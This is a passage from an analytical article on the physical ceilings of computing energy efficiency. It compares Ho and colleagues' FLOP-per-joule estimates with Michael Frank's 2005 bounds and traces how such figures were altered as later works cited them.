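| Quantity | Range | Ceiling at FP4 (FLOP/J) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 30–3,000 | 9 × 10^14 to 9 × 10^16 | 100× |
| Supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 V | 2.6 × 10^15 to 1.6 × 10^16 | 6× |
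| Energy per switch | 0.03–1 aJ | 2.8 × 10^15 to 1.6 × 10^16 | 6× |
| Wire length | 12.5–190 nm | 3.7 × 10^15 to 1.5 × 10^16 | 4× |
| Capacitance | 0.2–2 pF/cm | 4.4 × 10^15 to 1.4 × 10^16 | 3× |

The number of switches matters most by far. Published counts look very different, but they roughly agree about present circuits once the square rule converts them to FP4:

- The H100 has about 49,000 transistors for each FP16 operation. If a tenth of them switch, that is 4,900, or about 300 at FP4.
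- Michael Frank, whose estimates from 2005 come up again below, assumed 100,000 logic operations for each FP64 operation, or about 390 at FP4.
- Mamaluy and colleagues count thousands of switching events in an 8-bit multiply-accumulate. If the number is 2,500, that is 1,250 per FLOP, or about 310 at FP4.

The square rule is rough over such a wide range of precisions, so the close match is partly luck. Still, all three are near the middle of Ho and colleagues' range. It remains unclear how far a future design could go below 300 while remaining fast, reliable and programmable.

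The other main disagreement is over the minimum voltage. The studies that Ho and colleagues cite give minimums of 0.2 and 0.5 volts, and using the higher figure lowers the ceiling about threefold. Both figures can be right, because a chip running at 0.2 volts may save energy but be too slow to justify the cost of its silicon.

### How figures change in citation

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a CMOS floor of 100 fJ per operation, citing Ho and colleagues and a 2019 work by Marinella and Agarwal. That floor is about 30 to 470 times the energy per operation implied by Ho and colleagues' ceiling, depending on precision.

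The closest match in Ho and colleagues' paper is about 150 fJ for an FP16 operation, but they list it as the energy use of modern microprocessors. The review may have mistaken current energy use for a limit, or taken the number from the 2019 work alone. The review's own chip comparison also conflicts with the floor, since it lists Intel's Loihi 2, a digital CMOS chip, at 15 TOPS/W, or 67 fJ per operation, although operations on brain-inspired chips may not match those on GPUs. The mistake matters because the review uses the floor to argue that further progress needs fundamentally new devices and materials.

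Rounding has also changed the 207-fold estimate. Davidson and colleagues round it to about 200-fold and then to "~2 OOMs", which is 100-fold. They pair it with a baseline of 10^13 FLOP/J, about seven times the H100 figure that Ho and colleagues used. The rounded estimate happens to be close to the correct headroom over Rubin, a 2026 chip, which is about 120-fold at FP8.

Ho and colleagues treat Frank's 2005 figure of 10 billion FLOP/s per watt as a forecast that can be tested against later GPUs, but Frank meant it as a limit on 2005 technology.

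### How earlier ceilings have fared

Frank's *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* starts from the electrons in a logic signal, about 10,000 at the time, each with an energy of about one electronvolt. That makes roughly 1 fJ per signal, so one watt can power about a million logic operations per nanosecond. Frank estimates that these are enough for only about ten double-precision (FP64) operations. Even an ideal machine with no overhead beyond the arithmetic would therefore be limited to about 10 billion FLOP/s per watt.

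He expected the limit to rise as transistors improved. Ordinary field-effect transistors, the type in CMOS chips, would need at least about 100 electrons per signal, which left room for another hundredfold gain. Devices that used a single electron might allow a further hundredfold gain.

Frank also calculated other limits. *The Reversible Computing Question* (2005) lists bounds based on leakage, reliability and the Landauer limit, and *Reversible Computing*, a conference abstract, assumes 100 kT per logic operation. The table applies Frank's count of 100,000 logic operations per FP64 operation to each bound, then uses the square rule to compare the result with Rubin at FP8.

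| Frank's bound | Energy per logic operation | FP64 FLOP/J | Headroom over Rubin at FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of 2005 | 1 fJ | 10^10 | Exceeded 15-fold |
| 100 electrons per signal | 10 aJ | 10^12 | 7× |
| Leakage in fast transistors | 5 aJ | 2 × 10^12 | 13× |
| Reliability at 100 kT | 0.4 aJ | 2.4 × 10^13 | 160× |
| Reliability at one electronvolt | 0.16 aJ | 6 × 10^13 | 400× |
| Landauer limit | 0.003 aJ | 3.5 × 10^15 | 23,000× |

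Frank's estimate ranges from a level that chips have already passed to one 23,000 times above Rubin, depending only on which bound he uses. His figure for 100 kT is within about a third of Ho and colleagues' ceiling, although he calculated it many years earlier with a simpler method.

Later chips have exceeded only Frank's limit for 2005 technology. Rubin's listed FP64 speed works out to about 18 billion FLOP/s per watt. NVIDIA devotes little of the chip to FP64, and converting Rubin's FP8 efficiency to FP64 by the square rule gives about 150 billion. Both figures are above the 2005 limit of 10 billion, as Frank expected with better transistors, but well below his limit of 1,000 billion for field-effect transistors.

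Frank's *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005) predicted that conventional devices would stop improving by about 2015, at around 100 times their 2005 level. Frank assumed that performance would keep doubling every 1.5 years. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that efficiency has doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace a hundredfold gain takes 18 years instead of ten. Progress slowed well before the limit, so it continued past 2015. Forecasts that extend today's trend until it reaches a ceiling around 2040 could be wrong for the same reason.

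The two 2005 papers also start from different energies for a logic signal. One uses 10,000 electronvolts and the other uses 10,000 kT, which is about 40 times less. Both arrive at a hundredfold gain for conventional transistors, but one bases it on the number of electrons and the other on thermal noise, so the second result doesn't confirm the first.

Past predictions of limits from leakage have been unreliable. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that static power would dominate chips' energy use by the end of the decade. According to Ho and colleagues, that didn't happen, and fin-shaped transistors later cut leakage by orders of magnitude. Frank's leakage bound of about 5 aJ per switch predates that reduction. It hasn't been tested, because an advanced transistor still uses six to ten times as much energy.
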